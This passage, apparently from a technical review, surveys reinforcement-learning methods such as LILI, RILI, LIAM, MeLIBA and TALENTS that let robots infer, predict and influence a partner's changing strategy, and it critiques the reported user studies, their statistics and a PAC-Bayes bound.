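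After training, LILI's average reward was −0.72, close to the −0.54 of a robot that could see the target and far better than SAC's −5.05. Xie and colleagues then made the target less predictable. When they added random noise as large as the step itself, LILI's reward fell to −1.72. In another test, they made the target's direction depend on where the robot had finished in most of its last N interactions, and gave the encoder all N records. With N = 3 the reward was −0.90, but with N = 11 it was −4.49, not much better than SAC. The researchers expect people to rely on short histories because human memory and reasoning are limited, but they did not test this.

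### Latent models that leave out the robot's influence

Two of the methods that Xie and colleagues compared with LILI also learn latent variables. One is SLAC, which Lee, Nagabandi and colleagues (2019) developed in *Stochastic Latent Actor-Critic* for robots that learn from camera images. SLAC infers a hidden state at every timestep and trains it to reconstruct the robot's observations and predict the next hidden state. The critic uses this hidden state instead of the images. The hidden state could include a partner's strategy, but the model does not separate a strategy that stays constant during an interaction from things that change at every step.

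LILAC is closer to LILI. *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity* (Xie, Harrison and Finn, 2020) introduced it for conditions that drift between episodes, such as terrain, weather or a person's preferences. As in LILI, the decoder predicts the robot's transitions and rewards, and the encoder receives the critic's gradient. But LILAC's encoder infers the conditions of the interaction it reads, and a separate recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, predicts the conditions of the next one. Training penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the inferred distribution differs from the predicted one.

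LILAC's model draws the next value of the hidden variable from f(· | zᵢ), which depends on the current value but not on the robot's record τᵢ. This suits the weather, which the robot doesn't affect, but in the circle task the target moves according to where the robot stops. LILAC was the best of the comparison methods on that task, but it also learned to go to the centre.

LILAC's assumption may not be the only reason for its poor results. In another simulation, a lander had to reach a pad that alternated between two places whatever the lander did. LILAC models exactly this kind of change, but it landed on the pad only about half the time, no better than SAC, while LILI (no influence) nearly always succeeded. Xie and colleagues suspect that LILAC's penalty makes training harder. Some of LILI's advantage may therefore come from easier training rather than from modelling the robot's influence.

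LILI also had trouble in a realistic driving simulator, where another car blocked the lane in which the robot had last tried to pass. LILI (no influence) learned that the car switched lanes, and it eventually learned to pass every time. Before that, an occasional collision often left it unable to predict the car's next lane, and it failed several times in a row. Collisions ended the interaction early, so the encoder had a shorter record to use, and it had no access to earlier ones.

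### Air hockey against a robot and a person

Xie and colleagues also trained LILI on a physical air hockey table with two robot arms, one shooting and one blocking. The striker aimed left, middle or right, and changed its aim after every shot based on which side of the blocker the puck had ended up. The blocker saw only its own position and how far the puck had come down the table. It earned a reward of 1 for a block and another 1 if the shot was to the left, minus a penalty for being far from the puck.

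| Blocking robot | Shots blocked |
|---|---|
| Moving at random | 18% |
| SAC, no latent variable | 44% |
| LILI | 91% |

The figures for SAC and LILI cover the last 100 interactions of training. SAC had learned to defend one half of the table. LILI had learned to anticipate all three shots, and drew 41% of shots to the left, where the bonus was. No blocker could have drawn more than 50% there, because the striker never aimed at the same place twice in a row. With LILI (no influence), the striker shot equally often in each direction. LILI's average reward was 1.15 per interaction, compared with 1.0 for LILI (no influence).

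The blocker could do this because of the striker's rules for choosing its next shot. When the puck ends up to the blocker's left, the striker follows a shot to the left with one down the middle, and a shot down the middle with one to the left. The blocker can therefore keep the striker alternating between left and middle by always positioning itself slightly to the right of the puck.

This positioning probably also explains why the full policy failed with people. It had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, and it missed more often when people's aim was imperfect. Xie and colleagues judged it too brittle to test properly and used LILI (no influence) instead. An expert player practised for ten minutes and then took 40 shots at each robot. LILI (no influence) blocked 29 and SAC blocked 18.

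According to the post for the Stanford AI Lab, the player followed the same pattern as the robot striker. The 29 blocks therefore show that the learned predictions still worked despite a person's imperfect aim. They do not show whether the robot could anticipate someone who changed strategy in their own way, or whether it could influence a person. Xie and colleagues had planned a study with more than ten players, but pandemic restrictions kept them out of the laboratory until shortly before their deadline. All of LILI's influence results come from simulated or robotic partners that followed rules the researchers wrote.

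### What the decoder has to predict

LILI's decoder predicts only what will happen to the robot, so in the tower task the vector needs to include the position of the person's next block but not, say, which hand they use. The vector can leave out even more if the robot's experience is narrow. If the gripper always stays at 20, the vector need only record how far the person's block is from the middle, not on which side. The decoder would make no errors, but the vector would not indicate which way to reach if the robot later had to move.

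Other methods train the vector to predict the partner. Local Information Agent Modelling (LIAM), which Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed, updates its embedding at every timestep using the robot's own observations and actions. The decoder must reproduce what the partner sees and does at that moment. Training minimises

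(1/H) Σₜ [ (predicted observation − partner's observation)² − log p(partner's action | zₜ) ]

where H is the number of timesteps. LIAM needs the partner's data only during training, after which the robot keeps the encoder and discards the decoder. The critic's gradient does not reach the encoder, so the vector contains whatever helps to reproduce the partner's data, whether or not the robot can use it.

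Predicting what the partner sees is particularly helpful when the partner can see something the robot can't. In one of LIAM's test games, two agents must each go to the landmark of their own colour. Each can see the other's colour but not its own, and they can send each other messages. The first agent's colour is part of the second agent's observation, so the decoder can predict that observation correctly only if the vector contains the colour. The encoder has to infer the colour from how the partner reacts to messages. After ten timesteps, the decoder identified it correctly more than 90% of the time. In one episode, the agent first inferred that it was blue and moved towards the blue landmark, then turned towards the red one after further messages.

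Papoudakis and colleagues compared different targets for the decoder in this game. The agent earned the lowest reward of all the versions they tried when the decoder predicted the agent's own next observation and action. Removing either the partner's observations or the partner's actions from LIAM's target also reduced the reward substantially. VariBAD, which predicts the agent's own observations and rewards, did worse than LIAM too. Predicting which of ten fixed policies the partner was following came close to LIAM in the colour game, where the policies were clearly distinct, but not in the two other games.

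These results are evidence against predicting only the robot's own data, but they don't test LILI directly. To keep the comparison fair, Papoudakis and colleagues did not give VariBAD's encoder the rewards. LILI's encoder does receive them, and in the tower task they are the only evidence of the person's choice. The reward in the colour game also depends on each agent's distance from its landmark, so an encoder that received it could in principle have inferred the missing colour.

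#### Predicting the partner's future actions

*Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* (Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) presents MeLIBA (Meta Learning Interactive Bayesian Agents), which predicts the partner's actions from the current moment to the end of the episode. Its latent variable has a permanent part, for what stays constant about the partner, and a temporary part that can change at every step. The encoder returns a mean and a variance for each number in the latent variable, so the policy can take uncertainty about the partner into account. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises the KL divergence between the new belief and the previous one, which discourages large changes in the belief without evidence.

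MeLIBA was tested on the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and choose whether to swerve. If only one swerves, the driver who goes straight earns 8 points and the other gets nothing. If both swerve, they earn 1 point each, and if neither does, they each lose 1. MeLIBA played 13 rounds with a partner who swerved only after MeLIBA had swerved a fixed number of times in a row, which was one, two or three. The best strategy is to keep swerving until the partner does, which reveals the number, and then to go straight whenever the partner is about to swerve.

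Zintgraf and colleagues used one number for each part of the latent variable. The permanent number came to distinguish the three kinds of partner, and the temporary one corresponded to how many times the agents had swerved. MeLIBA learned the best approach, but a version with only the permanent number did not. That version could represent the partner's rule but not when the partner would next swerve.

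In a second game, two agents collected coloured coins and took them to matching banks. Some partners collected only one colour and others alternated, so it helped to find out what the partner was doing and go for the other coins. MeLIBA scored about 10, compared with 7.7 for a recurrent policy that learned from its rewards alone, without a decoder. A simple classifier could also identify the kind of partner accurately from MeLIBA's latent variable, but less accurately from the recurrent policy's memory. Zintgraf and colleagues conclude that predicting the partner helps most when the robot's reward reveals little about what kind of partner it has. In the tower task, the reward reveals a lot, because it depends directly on the person's block.

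| Method | What the encoder reads | What the decoder predicts | When the vector changes | Critic's gradient reaches the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LILI | robot's last interaction, with rewards | robot's states and rewards in the next interaction | between interactions | yes |
| LILAC | one interaction, with rewards | robot's states and rewards in the same interaction | between interactions | yes |
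| SLAC | robot's observations and actions | robot's observations | every timestep | no |
| LIAM | robot's observations and actions | partner's current observation and action | every timestep | no |
| MeLIBA | shared state, both agents' actions, robot's rewards | partner's future actions | every timestep | no |

If the decoder in the tower task had to predict the person's movements, the vector would have to include which hand they use and how fast they reach, even though neither affects the robot's reward. Because the vector has only a few numbers, these details could displace more useful information. But they could become useful if the task changed, for instance if the robot had to hand over a block instead of matching one, and a vector trained like LILI's probably wouldn't contain them. None of these targets necessarily makes the vector an estimate of the person's preferences, since a person's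 movements can be as ambiguous as the robot's rewards.

The choice also depends on what data the robot can get. LIAM needs a record of what the partner sees during training, which is easy to get in simulation but much harder with a person. It also needs the partner's behaviour to affect what the robot observes, or the vector will describe only an average partner. MeLIBA requires the partner's actions throughout. LILI needs neither the partner's observations nor their actions, so Parekh and Losey could use the same kind of target for a robot that never saw which block the person picked.

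LIAM and MeLIBA update their vectors during an episode, so they can correct a wrong initial estimate of the partner, whereas LILI uses the same vector until the interaction ends. But neither LIAM nor MeLIBA models a partner who learns from one episode to the next. LIAM's partners each keep one fixed policy for the whole episode, and MeLIBA's partners lose their memory when it ends. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest adding a third latent variable for how the partner learns, but they left this to future work.

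### Changes since 2025

Some recent methods extend LIAM's approach to more partners or use a different type of network. *Shapley Machine* (2025) describes POAM, which predicts every teammate's observations and actions from a single embedding. *TransAM* (2025) encodes the agent's own record with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, instead of LIAM's recurrent network.

*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) adds a second latent variable, which changes more slowly and represents the rule by which the person moves from one strategy to the next. For example, a driver may yield the first few times a robot merges in front of them, then start accelerating to keep it out. LILI has no variable for this change because it learns a single rule and assumes the rule stays the same.

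Their full model is a MOMDP in which both the strategy and the rule are hidden. They show that methods like LILI's follow from it if the robot uses a single best estimate instead of a belief, treats the rule as constant, and plans as if it will discover the hidden variables at the next step. Because of this last simplification, the robot has no reason to act just to gain information, as Sadigh and colleagues' car does when it nudges towards another lane.

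Sagheb and colleagues repeated the circle task with 50 simulated people and 100 interactions for each. The robot that used the full model trapped its partner at the top of the circle, but the robot that used a learned latent variable did not. This is consistent with LILI's earlier success, because the learned method was Parekh and Losey's later one and the new partners could change their rules. Both robots could also see the partner's position, which LILI's robot could not. The full model takes much more computation, and Sagheb and colleagues acknowledge that solving it becomes impractical as the number of state and action dimensions grows.

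*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian et al., 2026), a method for repeated lane merges, keeps the two timescales but replaces the learned encoder with a particle filter, which estimates hidden variables using a collection of weighted guesses. The slow variable is the person's belief about how defensively the robot drives, and the fast one is the person's current strategy. Each guess about the belief has its own set of guesses about the strategy. The filter gives more weight to strategies that make the person's observed actions likely under a Boltzmann choice rule. It also updates its estimate of the person's belief using the gap between the cars and how fast that gap is closing.

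In this model, the designers chose what the strategy represents. Its numbers are the weights the driver currently gives to concerns such as slow progress and the risk of a collision. These weights depend on the driver's belief about the robot, so a driver who comes to see the robot as timid will give more weight to getting ahead. Mun and colleagues can therefore interpret the robot's estimate directly, which nobody can do with LILI's eight numbers. But the robot has to observe the driver's actions, and the designers have to know in advance which concerns matter to drivers and how drivers' beliefs about the robot change the weights.

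## Handling partners who change strategy by different rules

LILI learns one rule for how strategies change, so it predicts that every partner will react to the robot in the same way, but people react differently. Suppose that in the tower task the person has just taken the block at 0 while the robot took the block at 30. A collaborative partner will copy the robot and take the block at 30 next, while a competitive one will take the block at 0 again because it is the farthest from 30. LILI's encoder receives only the robot's record of the interaction, which is the same for both partners, so it cannot distinguish them. If the two are equally likely, the robot will end up an average of 15 centimetres from the person's block, wherever it stops between 0 and 30.

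The robot can distinguish the two rules by looking at the interaction before that one. If the robot took the block at 0 then, the person copied it, but if it took the block at 40, the person moved as far away as possible. *RILI* (Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022) therefore gives the encoder the last four interactions instead of one. The encoder is a recurrent network that outputs ten numbers representing the partner's next strategy, and it has to infer the partner's rule to do so. A later version by Parekh and Losey represents the rule with a separate vector, p.

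### Separate vectors for the strategy and the rule

The later version of RILI predicts the partner's next strategy with four small networks. The vectors z and p have ten numbers each.

| Network | What it reads | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy encoder | the record of one interaction | the strategy z in that interaction |
| Rule encoder | the last four values of z | the rule p, as a mean and a standard deviation |
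| Predictor | p, the latest z and the latest record | the next z, as a mean and a standard deviation |
| Decoder | a strategy, plus the robot's states and actions | the robot's rewards |

Training minimises the sum of three terms. The strategy term makes z describe the interaction it came from:

L_z = ‖ rᵢ − D(ξᵢ, zᵢ) ‖, where zᵢ = E_z(τᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the list of rewards in interaction i, ξᵢ is the robot's states and actions without the rewards, D is the decoder and E_z is the strategy encoder. The prediction term applies the same decoder to the next interaction:

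L_φ = ‖ rᵢ₊₁ − D(ξᵢ₊₁, φ(p, zᵢ, τᵢ)) ‖, where p = E_p(zᵢ, zᵢ₋₁, zᵢ₋₂, zᵢ₋₃)

Here φ is the predictor and E_p is the rule encoder. Since nobody tells the robot which rule the partner follows, p becomes useful only by making this error smaller. The remaining term is the KL divergence between the distributions that the rule encoder and predictor return and a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For each number in the vectors it equals

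½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. The penalty is zero when a number carries no information about the partner, and it grows as the mean moves away from 0 or the standard deviation shrinks.

RILI's decoder predicts only rewards, whereas LILI's also predicts the robot's next states, though this makes no difference in the tower task. RILI trains its encoders on these three terms alone, while LILI also uses the critic's error to train its encoder.

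The rule encoder receives four strategies but no direct record of what the robot did in between, even though a rule like copying can't be recognised from the person's blocks alone. Parekh and Losey explain that each z already summarises a whole interaction. However, z only has to contain the position of the person's block to reproduce the rewards, while it must also contain the robot's position to reveal copying. Training can add the robot's position because the prediction term also adjusts the strategy encoder. The vector meant to represent the person's strategy then presumably mixes the person's choice with the robot's, which is another reason to be cautious about reading it as something the person wants.

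The policy takes the robot's state, the predicted z, p and the standard deviation of the prediction. The standard deviation lets the robot choose differently when it is unsure. If all five blocks are equally likely, the middle block is 12 centimetres from the person's choice on average and an end block is 20, so the middle is the safer guess. Reaching for an end block is better only if the prediction is good. The training objective is the same as LILI's, so the policy can also learn to influence the partner.

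### Tracking changing rules in simulation

Parekh and Losey tested RILI on three simulated tasks from earlier work: reaching a hidden target on a circle, passing another car, and moving a robot arm to whichever of three objects the partner had chosen. For each task they wrote four or five rules for the partner, some of which made it react to the robot while others made it ignore the robot completely. After each interaction there was a 1% chance that the rule would change, without a signal to the robot.

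They compared RILI with SAC, LILI, SILI (a variant of LILI that encourages the robot to keep the partner's strategy stable), and an oracle that could see the partner's strategy. In all three tasks, RILI's rewards converged to the oracle's, while LILI's and SILI's stayed closer to SAC's. On the circle, RILI learned to trap the target near its own starting point, as LILI had when the target followed one rule. With four rules, LILI ended its interactions inside the circle and no longer influenced the target.

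In a harder version of the circle task, the target moved by a fixed step after every interaction, and each new rule was a new step size drawn from the range between half a turn clockwise and half a turn counterclockwise. Over 30,000 interactions, the robot met about 300 rules. RILI again converged to the oracle's rewards. LILI and SILI did no better than a robot that always goes to the centre.

This result doesn't show that the separate vector p caused the improvement. A robot can learn where the target is from one interaction, but it needs at least two to learn how far the target moves, so a method that reads only the last interaction cannot do well. The natural control would be LILI with four interactions as input, but none of the four comparison methods was of this kind, even though Xie and colleagues had already given LILI several records in one of their own tests. The robot's actions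 also didn't affect the targets in this version, so the task tests prediction but not influence.

#### Old partners and unfamiliar ones

A robot that keeps learning from new partners might forget how to work with earlier ones. To test this, Parekh and Losey froze the networks after those 30,000 interactions and brought back the first five partners for 1,000 interactions each. RILI still performed close to the oracle, which they interpret as evidence that it remembers past partners, at least to some extent. But RILI may have performed well without remembering them, because it had since met very similar partners. With 300 step sizes spread around the circle, the average gap between neighbouring ones is only 1.2 degrees.

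To test the robot outside its training range, the researchers asked people online how they would evade it and turned the answers into four new rules. One was to move to the point on the circle opposite the robot. Another was to go to the far left if the robot finished on the right, and otherwise to the far right. Unlike the fixed steps the robot had trained on, all four rules depended on what it did. Every method's rewards dropped at first. RILI then recovered to near the oracle's level over 1,000 interactions, while LILI and SILI returned to SAC's level. That many interactions is a lot to ask of a person. Parekh and Losey's 30 interactions with a real robot arm took up to 20 minutes, and at that pace 1,000 would take up to about 11 hours.

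The original version of RILI included a faster way to adapt, called RILI-Transfer. It works because a new partner rarely calls for entirely new movements. Parekh and colleagues froze the policy, grouped the robot's stored movements into between 10 and 80 representative ones, and retrained only the encoder and decoder on the new partner. Before each interaction, the decoder predicted the total reward of every representative movement, and the robot carried out the one with the highest prediction. In tests of 500 interactions, a robot trained with three rules adapted quickly to a fourth in all three simulated tasks. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when none of the stored movements suits the new partner.

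#### When rules change often

The rule encoder assumes that the partner followed one rule throughout the four interactions it reads. Four strategies contain three changes of strategy, and the predictor has to forecast the next. For all four changes to follow the same rule, the partner must pass up three chances to switch. If they switch with probability q after each interaction, this happens with probability (1 − q)³:

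| Chance of a new rule after each interaction | Chance that one rule covers the history and the forecast |
|---|---|
| 1% | 97% |
| 5% | 86% |
| 10% | 73% |
| 20% | 51% |

Parekh and Losey's results are consistent with this calculation. RILI performed close to the oracle at switching rates of 1% and 5%. At 20%, every learning method did worse, though RILI was still the best of them. RILI also fell short of the oracle in a longer task where the partner chose three of eight objects in a particular order, even after 50,000 interactions.

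Mon-Williams, Stouraitis and Vijayakumar (2023), in *A behavioural transformer for effective collaboration*, argue that the types of network used in LILI, SILI and RILI handle long histories poorly and may struggle when a person changes within an episode. They instead use a transformer to update the latent at every timestep from the last 25 timesteps. They trained it with simulated people whose choices combined a constant tendency, a reaction to the previous episode and a quicker reaction to the previous action. It adapted to these simulated people faster than the comparison methods did, but no real people took part.

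Later work has made recovery from a switch faster, again with simulated partners. *CooT* (2025) had an agent play a few episodes of Overcooked, a cooking game, with one partner, then replaced that partner with one that had a different bias, such as a strong aversion to picking up dishes. The agent matched its usual score with the new partner after 3.67 episodes on average and six at most. These figures can't be compared directly with RILI's, because an episode of cooking involves many more decisions than choosing one block.

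All of these methods model a rule as holding for a while and then changing for reasons unrelated to the robot. Rules that drift because of the robot's actions require an additional model, such as the one Sagheb and colleagues proposed.

### Playing tag with people

Parekh and Losey's first study with people was a virtual game of tag. In each round, the person clicked on a hiding place on a circle. The robot was a point that started halfway between the centre and the top, and it had ten timesteps to reach the hiding place. The person then saw where the robot had stopped, but the robot never saw the hiding place. In early trials everyone chose the point opposite the robot, so the researchers limited moves to a quarter of the circle to get more varied behaviour. Otherwise people could use any rule and change it whenever they liked.

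Twenty-two people played against both LILI and RILI, in an order that varied from person to person. Each method began with no experience and kept learning from one person to the next, for 15,000 rounds in total. RILI caught people 37% more often than LILI, with a catch defined as finishing within half a radius of the hiding place.

The researchers also checked whether the robot influenced where people hid. The robot earned more reward when they hid in the upper half of the circle, near its starting point. Someone who moved at random would hide there in about half of the rounds. Over the last 1,000 rounds, people hid there significantly more often with RILI than with LILI.

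That is weak evidence of influence. If everyone played about equally long, each person played roughly 680 rounds against each method, so the last 1,000 rounds came mostly from two people. The reported significance is also too strong. For the number of catches, Parekh and Losey report a Wilcoxon signed-rank statistic of Z = −12.8. With one pair of scores per person, Z cannot exceed about 4.1 in magnitude, even if all 22 people favour the same method. They must have counted individual rounds as separate data points, although rounds played by the same person are hardly independent. The 37% difference may well be real, but the study gives no good measure of how much it would vary with another group of people.

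### Matching towers after simulated practice

In the tower study the robot had to adapt much faster. LILI and RILI each trained for 10,000 interactions with the three simulated partners: one that copied the robot, one that avoided its choice and one that ignored it. Then 11 people did 30 interactions with each method.

RILI matched the person's block more often than LILI did for 10 of the 11 participants. By a sign test, which counts each person once and so doesn't treat interactions as independent, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 1.2% of the time. The exception was a participant who apparently changed rules by accident. They cycled through the blocks with LILI, as one of the simulated partners had, but with RILI they started at the ends and worked inwards, an order the robot had never encountered.

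The robots' choices show how the two methods differed.

| | Middle block | Blocks at either end |
|---|---|---|
| LILI robot | 86.7% | – |
| People working with LILI | 33.6% | – |
| RILI robot | 24% | 39% |
| People working with RILI | 22% | 41% |

LILI had settled on the safe guess. RILI reached for the ends about as often as people did, which it would do only if it assigned some confidence to its predictions. The number of matches suggests that it often chose the right end at the right time, though the similar percentages don't prove this.

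People also took the middle block more often with LILI, partly because two of them copied the robot's last choice. LILI almost always took the middle, so these two ended up there as well, and LILI got its best scores with them. Someone who saw only their blocks might conclude that they liked the colour in the middle. RILI matched them even more often, but it didn't need to model their reasons for copying. A person who copies to be helpful and one who copies to save thinking could have the same p.

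Parekh and colleagues had run a different tower study with the original version. A Panda robot arm pushed four blocks to different distances across the table, and the person stacked them. The robot's reward was 0 if every block was in the right place for a target tower, which the person was never shown, and −800 if none was. The experimenters asked 18 people to build from the top down, the middle out or the ends in. The robot had not encountered the last of these rules in training. Half the people worked with RILI-Transfer and the other half with SILI, which leaves about three people for each combination of method and building rule.

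Within 35 interactions, RILI-Transfer earned more reward than SILI under all three building rules. It had learned to place the blocks at different distances, so that people took the nearest first. SILI often left the blocks at similar distances, and people then stacked them roughly at random. This shows that a robot can steer real people towards an outcome that earns it more reward, which LILI's experiments had not shown. However, the experimenters had assigned the rules that made people steerable, and someone who wanted to build a different tower could have ignored the distances.

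### A bound for partners the robot has not met

Tests with a few people leave open how the robot would do with the next one. Parekh and Losey address this with a PAC-Bayes bound. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct": with a chosen probability, the true average cost lies below a limit calculated from a sample. Suppose the robot has worked with N partners whose rules come at random from some population, and suppose its cost, the negative of its reward, has been rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. They state that with probability at least 1 − δ,

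C_new ≤ C_seen + √[ (KL + ln(2√N / δ)) / (2N) ]

C_seen is the average cost with the N partners, and C_new is the average cost over the whole population. KL is the divergence between the standard normal distribution and the distribution that the networks return for z and p.

With a KL of 5 and δ = 0.05, the square root has these values:

| Number of partners | Amount added to the measured cost |
|---|---|
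| 10 | 0.70 |
| 22 | 0.48 |
| 40 | 0.36 |
| 300 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 |

A robot with a measured cost of 0.2 would then have a guaranteed cost of at most 0.34 after 300 partners. After 10 partners the limit would be 0.90, which is barely useful because the cost can't exceed 1 anyway. N counts partners, so thousands of extra rounds with the same ten people would not reduce the amount added to the measured cost. Even a KL of zero would only reduce that amount to 0.49. A user study with 11 people therefore gives a very weak guarantee, which applies only to the population they came from. Parekh and Losey's tower study had 11 participants, all young men from one university.

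To test the bound, the researchers trained RILI with 10, 20, 30 and 40 step sizes on the circle, froze the networks, and measured the cost with 1,000 new step sizes. The cost was below the bound every time and fell as the number of training partners grew. But the bound is loose with so few partners, so the cost could stay below it even if the theory were wrong.

### Analysis: does the bound hold for RILI?

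Parekh and Losey derive their bound by matching each part of RILI to a part of a standard result for supervised learning. Judging by the definitions, the match looks doubtful. This objection is theoretical, and their simulations neither confirm nor contradict it.

*Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes the standard setting, in which the learner starts with a probability distribution over predictors, chosen without looking at the data. The learner then uses the data to move to a new distribution over the same predictors, and the KL term measures how far it has moved. *Learning under Model Misspecification* (2019) notes that the guarantee holds for all such new distributions at once, provided the data points are independent draws from one source. The learner can therefore choose its new distribution after seeing the data, with the KL term penalizing how far it moves to fit them.

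RILI's distribution is over z and p, which describe a partner. The predictor consists of the networks' weights, which have no distribution and don't appear in the KL term. The robot also has no single new distribution, because the networks return a different one for every history of interactions. Parekh and Losey hold the weights fixed when they apply the bound. But training has already fitted those weights to the same N partners whose costs go into C_seen, and the bound includes no penalty for that fitting.

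The formula could fail for a robot that memorises its partners. Suppose there are 100 training partners, each of whom always hides in one place, and the networks have stored the right response to every one. The networks could label the partners by using seven of the twenty numbers in z and p as switches, since seven switches have 128 settings. With means of about 0.95 or −0.95 and standard deviations of about 0.32, the KL is about 8, and random noise flips at least one switch only about 1% of the time. The measured cost is then at most about 0.01, and the formula limits the cost with new partners to about 0.27. But the networks could send the robot to the wrong side of the circle for any history they had not stored, so the true cost with new partners could be close to 1.

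Trained networks rarely behave this badly, and RILI evidently did not in the circle task, but a bound is meant to rule such cases out. Related work on other models does this by adding a proof step or an assumption. *VIB is Half Bayes* (2020) considers classifiers trained with a KL penalty on the code for each input, much like RILI's penalty. It finds that this objective does not by itself bound the true error, and that a valid bound requires a second application of PAC-Bayes. *Embodied Active Learning of Generative Sensor-Object Models* (2024) gives a bound for variational autoencoders, the family of networks that includes RILI's rule encoder and predictor. It assumes that the encoder and decoder are Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that their outputs can change only so fast as their inputs change, which limits how differently a network can treat a stored partner and a similar new one. Parekh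 and Losey state no such condition for their bound.

A simpler guarantee is available to anyone who can find new partners. If the designers freeze the robot and test it with N people who played no part in its training, Hoeffding's inequality says that with probability at least 1 − δ the true average cost exceeds the measured one by no more than

√[ ln(1/δ) / (2N) ]

This formula needs no KL term, because the weights cannot have been fitted to people the robot had never met. For the 1,000 new step sizes on the circle, with δ = 0.05, it gives a margin of 0.04. Parekh and Losey's measurements therefore support RILI's performance in that task much better than their bound does. For 11 new people the margin is 0.37, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 150 people.

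## Choosing between discrete types and learned embeddings

A robot can represent its partner as one of a few types, as in Nikolaidis and colleagues' work, or as a learned vector, as in LILI and RILI. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) argues that a finite set of partners is too limited to represent everyone an agent might meet. A continuous embedding can represent partners who fall between those in the training data.

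However, a single policy for many partners may stop adapting to any of them. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a signalling game. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and signals it with one of four letters. Bob earns 1 point for guessing the number, loses 1 for a wrong guess, and gets 0 if he passes. Agents that train together develop a private code, and there are 24 possible one-to-one codes. If Bob doesn't know the code, guessing earns him −0.5 on average, so he should pass. He could learn it over the game's 16 rounds, because he sees the number after each one. But a single policy for Bob became less adaptive as the pool of training partners grew. An agent that inferred which kind of Alice it had and used a policy specialised for her kept adapting.

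### Turning an embedding into types

TALENTS (Team Adaptation via LatEnt No-regreT Strategies) combines the two approaches by learning an embedding and then dividing it into types. Li, Shi and colleagues introduced it in July 2025 in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* and gave a fuller account that November in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*. Both papers describe the same method and report identical statistics from a 119-person user study, so this is one study. The scores with simulated partners differ because the team used different training populations for each paper.

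The agents play a harder version of the cooking game Overcooked, with two recipes, three cooking stations and a time limit on each order. Simulated cooks first play 500 to 700 games with one another. A variational autoencoder then learns to summarise 50 timesteps of what one cook saw and did as eight numbers. Its decoder uses these numbers and the current observation to predict the cook's next 50 actions.

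K-means clustering divides the resulting vectors into K groups. It assigns each vector to the nearest of K centres, moves every centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The team chose K by the silhouette score, which for each vector is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other vectors in its group and b is the average distance to those in the nearest other group. The score approaches 1 when groups are compact and far apart. In one kitchen, called Open, the average was highest with 11 groups.

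Each group becomes a type. To train the cooperator, the agent that will later work with people, the program picks a type for each game, draws a vector from it, and lets the decoder play the partner. The cooperator has one policy network that scores 27 high-level actions, and it learns 27 adjustments to those scores for each type. When the network instead received an encoding of the type as an extra input, the cooperator behaved less distinctly with different partners and performed worse.

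With a new partner, TALENTS uses its decoder to predict the partner's next action once for each type, and gives more weight to the types that predict well. The team avoids running the encoder on the partner's behaviour, which they consider brittle because people behave differently from the simulated cooks the encoder was trained on. The most direct test of types against embeddings would compare this method with a version that does encode the partner, but the team's comparisons don't include one.

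They did vary the number of types in the Open kitchen:

| Number of types | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 651 |
| 2 | 702 |
| 4 | 620 |
| 8 | 741 |
| 11 | 866 |
| 14 | 725 |
| 16 | 649 |

With one type, the cooperator treats all partners alike. Using 11 types raised the score by a third, but 16 were no better than one, presumably because similar types are hard to tell apart and each gets less training. The number of types mattered less in Ni and colleagues' own Overcooked tests, where any number from two to five gave similar results.

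### Keeping the belief ready to change

TALENTS tracks the partner's type with the fixed-share rule, which has two steps:

w̃(c) ∝ w(c) · p(a | c)^η

w′(c) = (1 − α) · w̃(c) + α/K

Here w(c) is the weight of type c, p(a | c) is the probability that a partner of that type would take the action just observed, and η is a learning rate. The first step is Bayes' rule if η is 1. The second step redistributes a fraction α of the total weight equally among all K types, so that none becomes negligible.

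Suppose the tower-building robot again considers an accommodating partner, who matches it with probability 0.8, and one set on their own choice, who matches it with probability 0.3. It starts with an even belief and sees ten matches in a row, followed by mismatches. With η = 1 and α = 0.05, its belief in "accommodating" changes as follows:

| Observations | Plain Bayes | Fixed share |
|---|---|---|
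| Ten matches | 99.99% | 96% |
| Then one mismatch | 99.98% | 86% |
| Two mismatches | 99.9% | 62% |
| Three mismatches | 99.8% | 33% |
| Seven mismatches | 74% | 4% |
| Eight mismatches | 45% | 4% |

Plain Bayes needs eight mismatches to reverse its conclusion, because each earlier match multiplied the odds by 0.8/0.3 and each mismatch multiplies them by 0.2/0.7. After 100 matches, it would need 79 mismatches, while fixed share would still need three.

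In the earlier example, reaching early for the previous block earned 1 if the person took it again and −2 if they didn't. Reaching is worthwhile if the robot's belief that the person is "accommodating" is above about 73%. During a run of mismatches, the fixed-share robot therefore reaches twice and loses 4, while the plain Bayesian robot reaches eight times and loses 16.

The drawback is that the robot's belief levels off at 96%, however many matches it sees. If an accommodating partner happens to mismatch twice in a row, the robot also stops reaching until the next match. These interruptions serve little purpose if people rarely change type.

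TALENTS uses much stronger sharing, with α = 0.4 at every timestep and η = 0.2. With 11 types, no type's weight can exceed 0.64. The weights rank the types but are not probabilities that the partner belongs to each, and the cooperator acts only on the highest-weighted type.

The team tested the rule by swapping the partner halfway through a game. Without sharing, the agent stuck with the first partner's type and earned less in the second half.

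#### Good predictions and good responses

Fixed share comes with a guarantee about regret, which is the agent's total prediction loss minus the loss from the best sequence of types chosen in hindsight. Over T timesteps with K types, if that sequence has m stretches of constant type and α is well chosen, regret grows no faster than

√[ T · (m ln K + m ln(T/m)) ]

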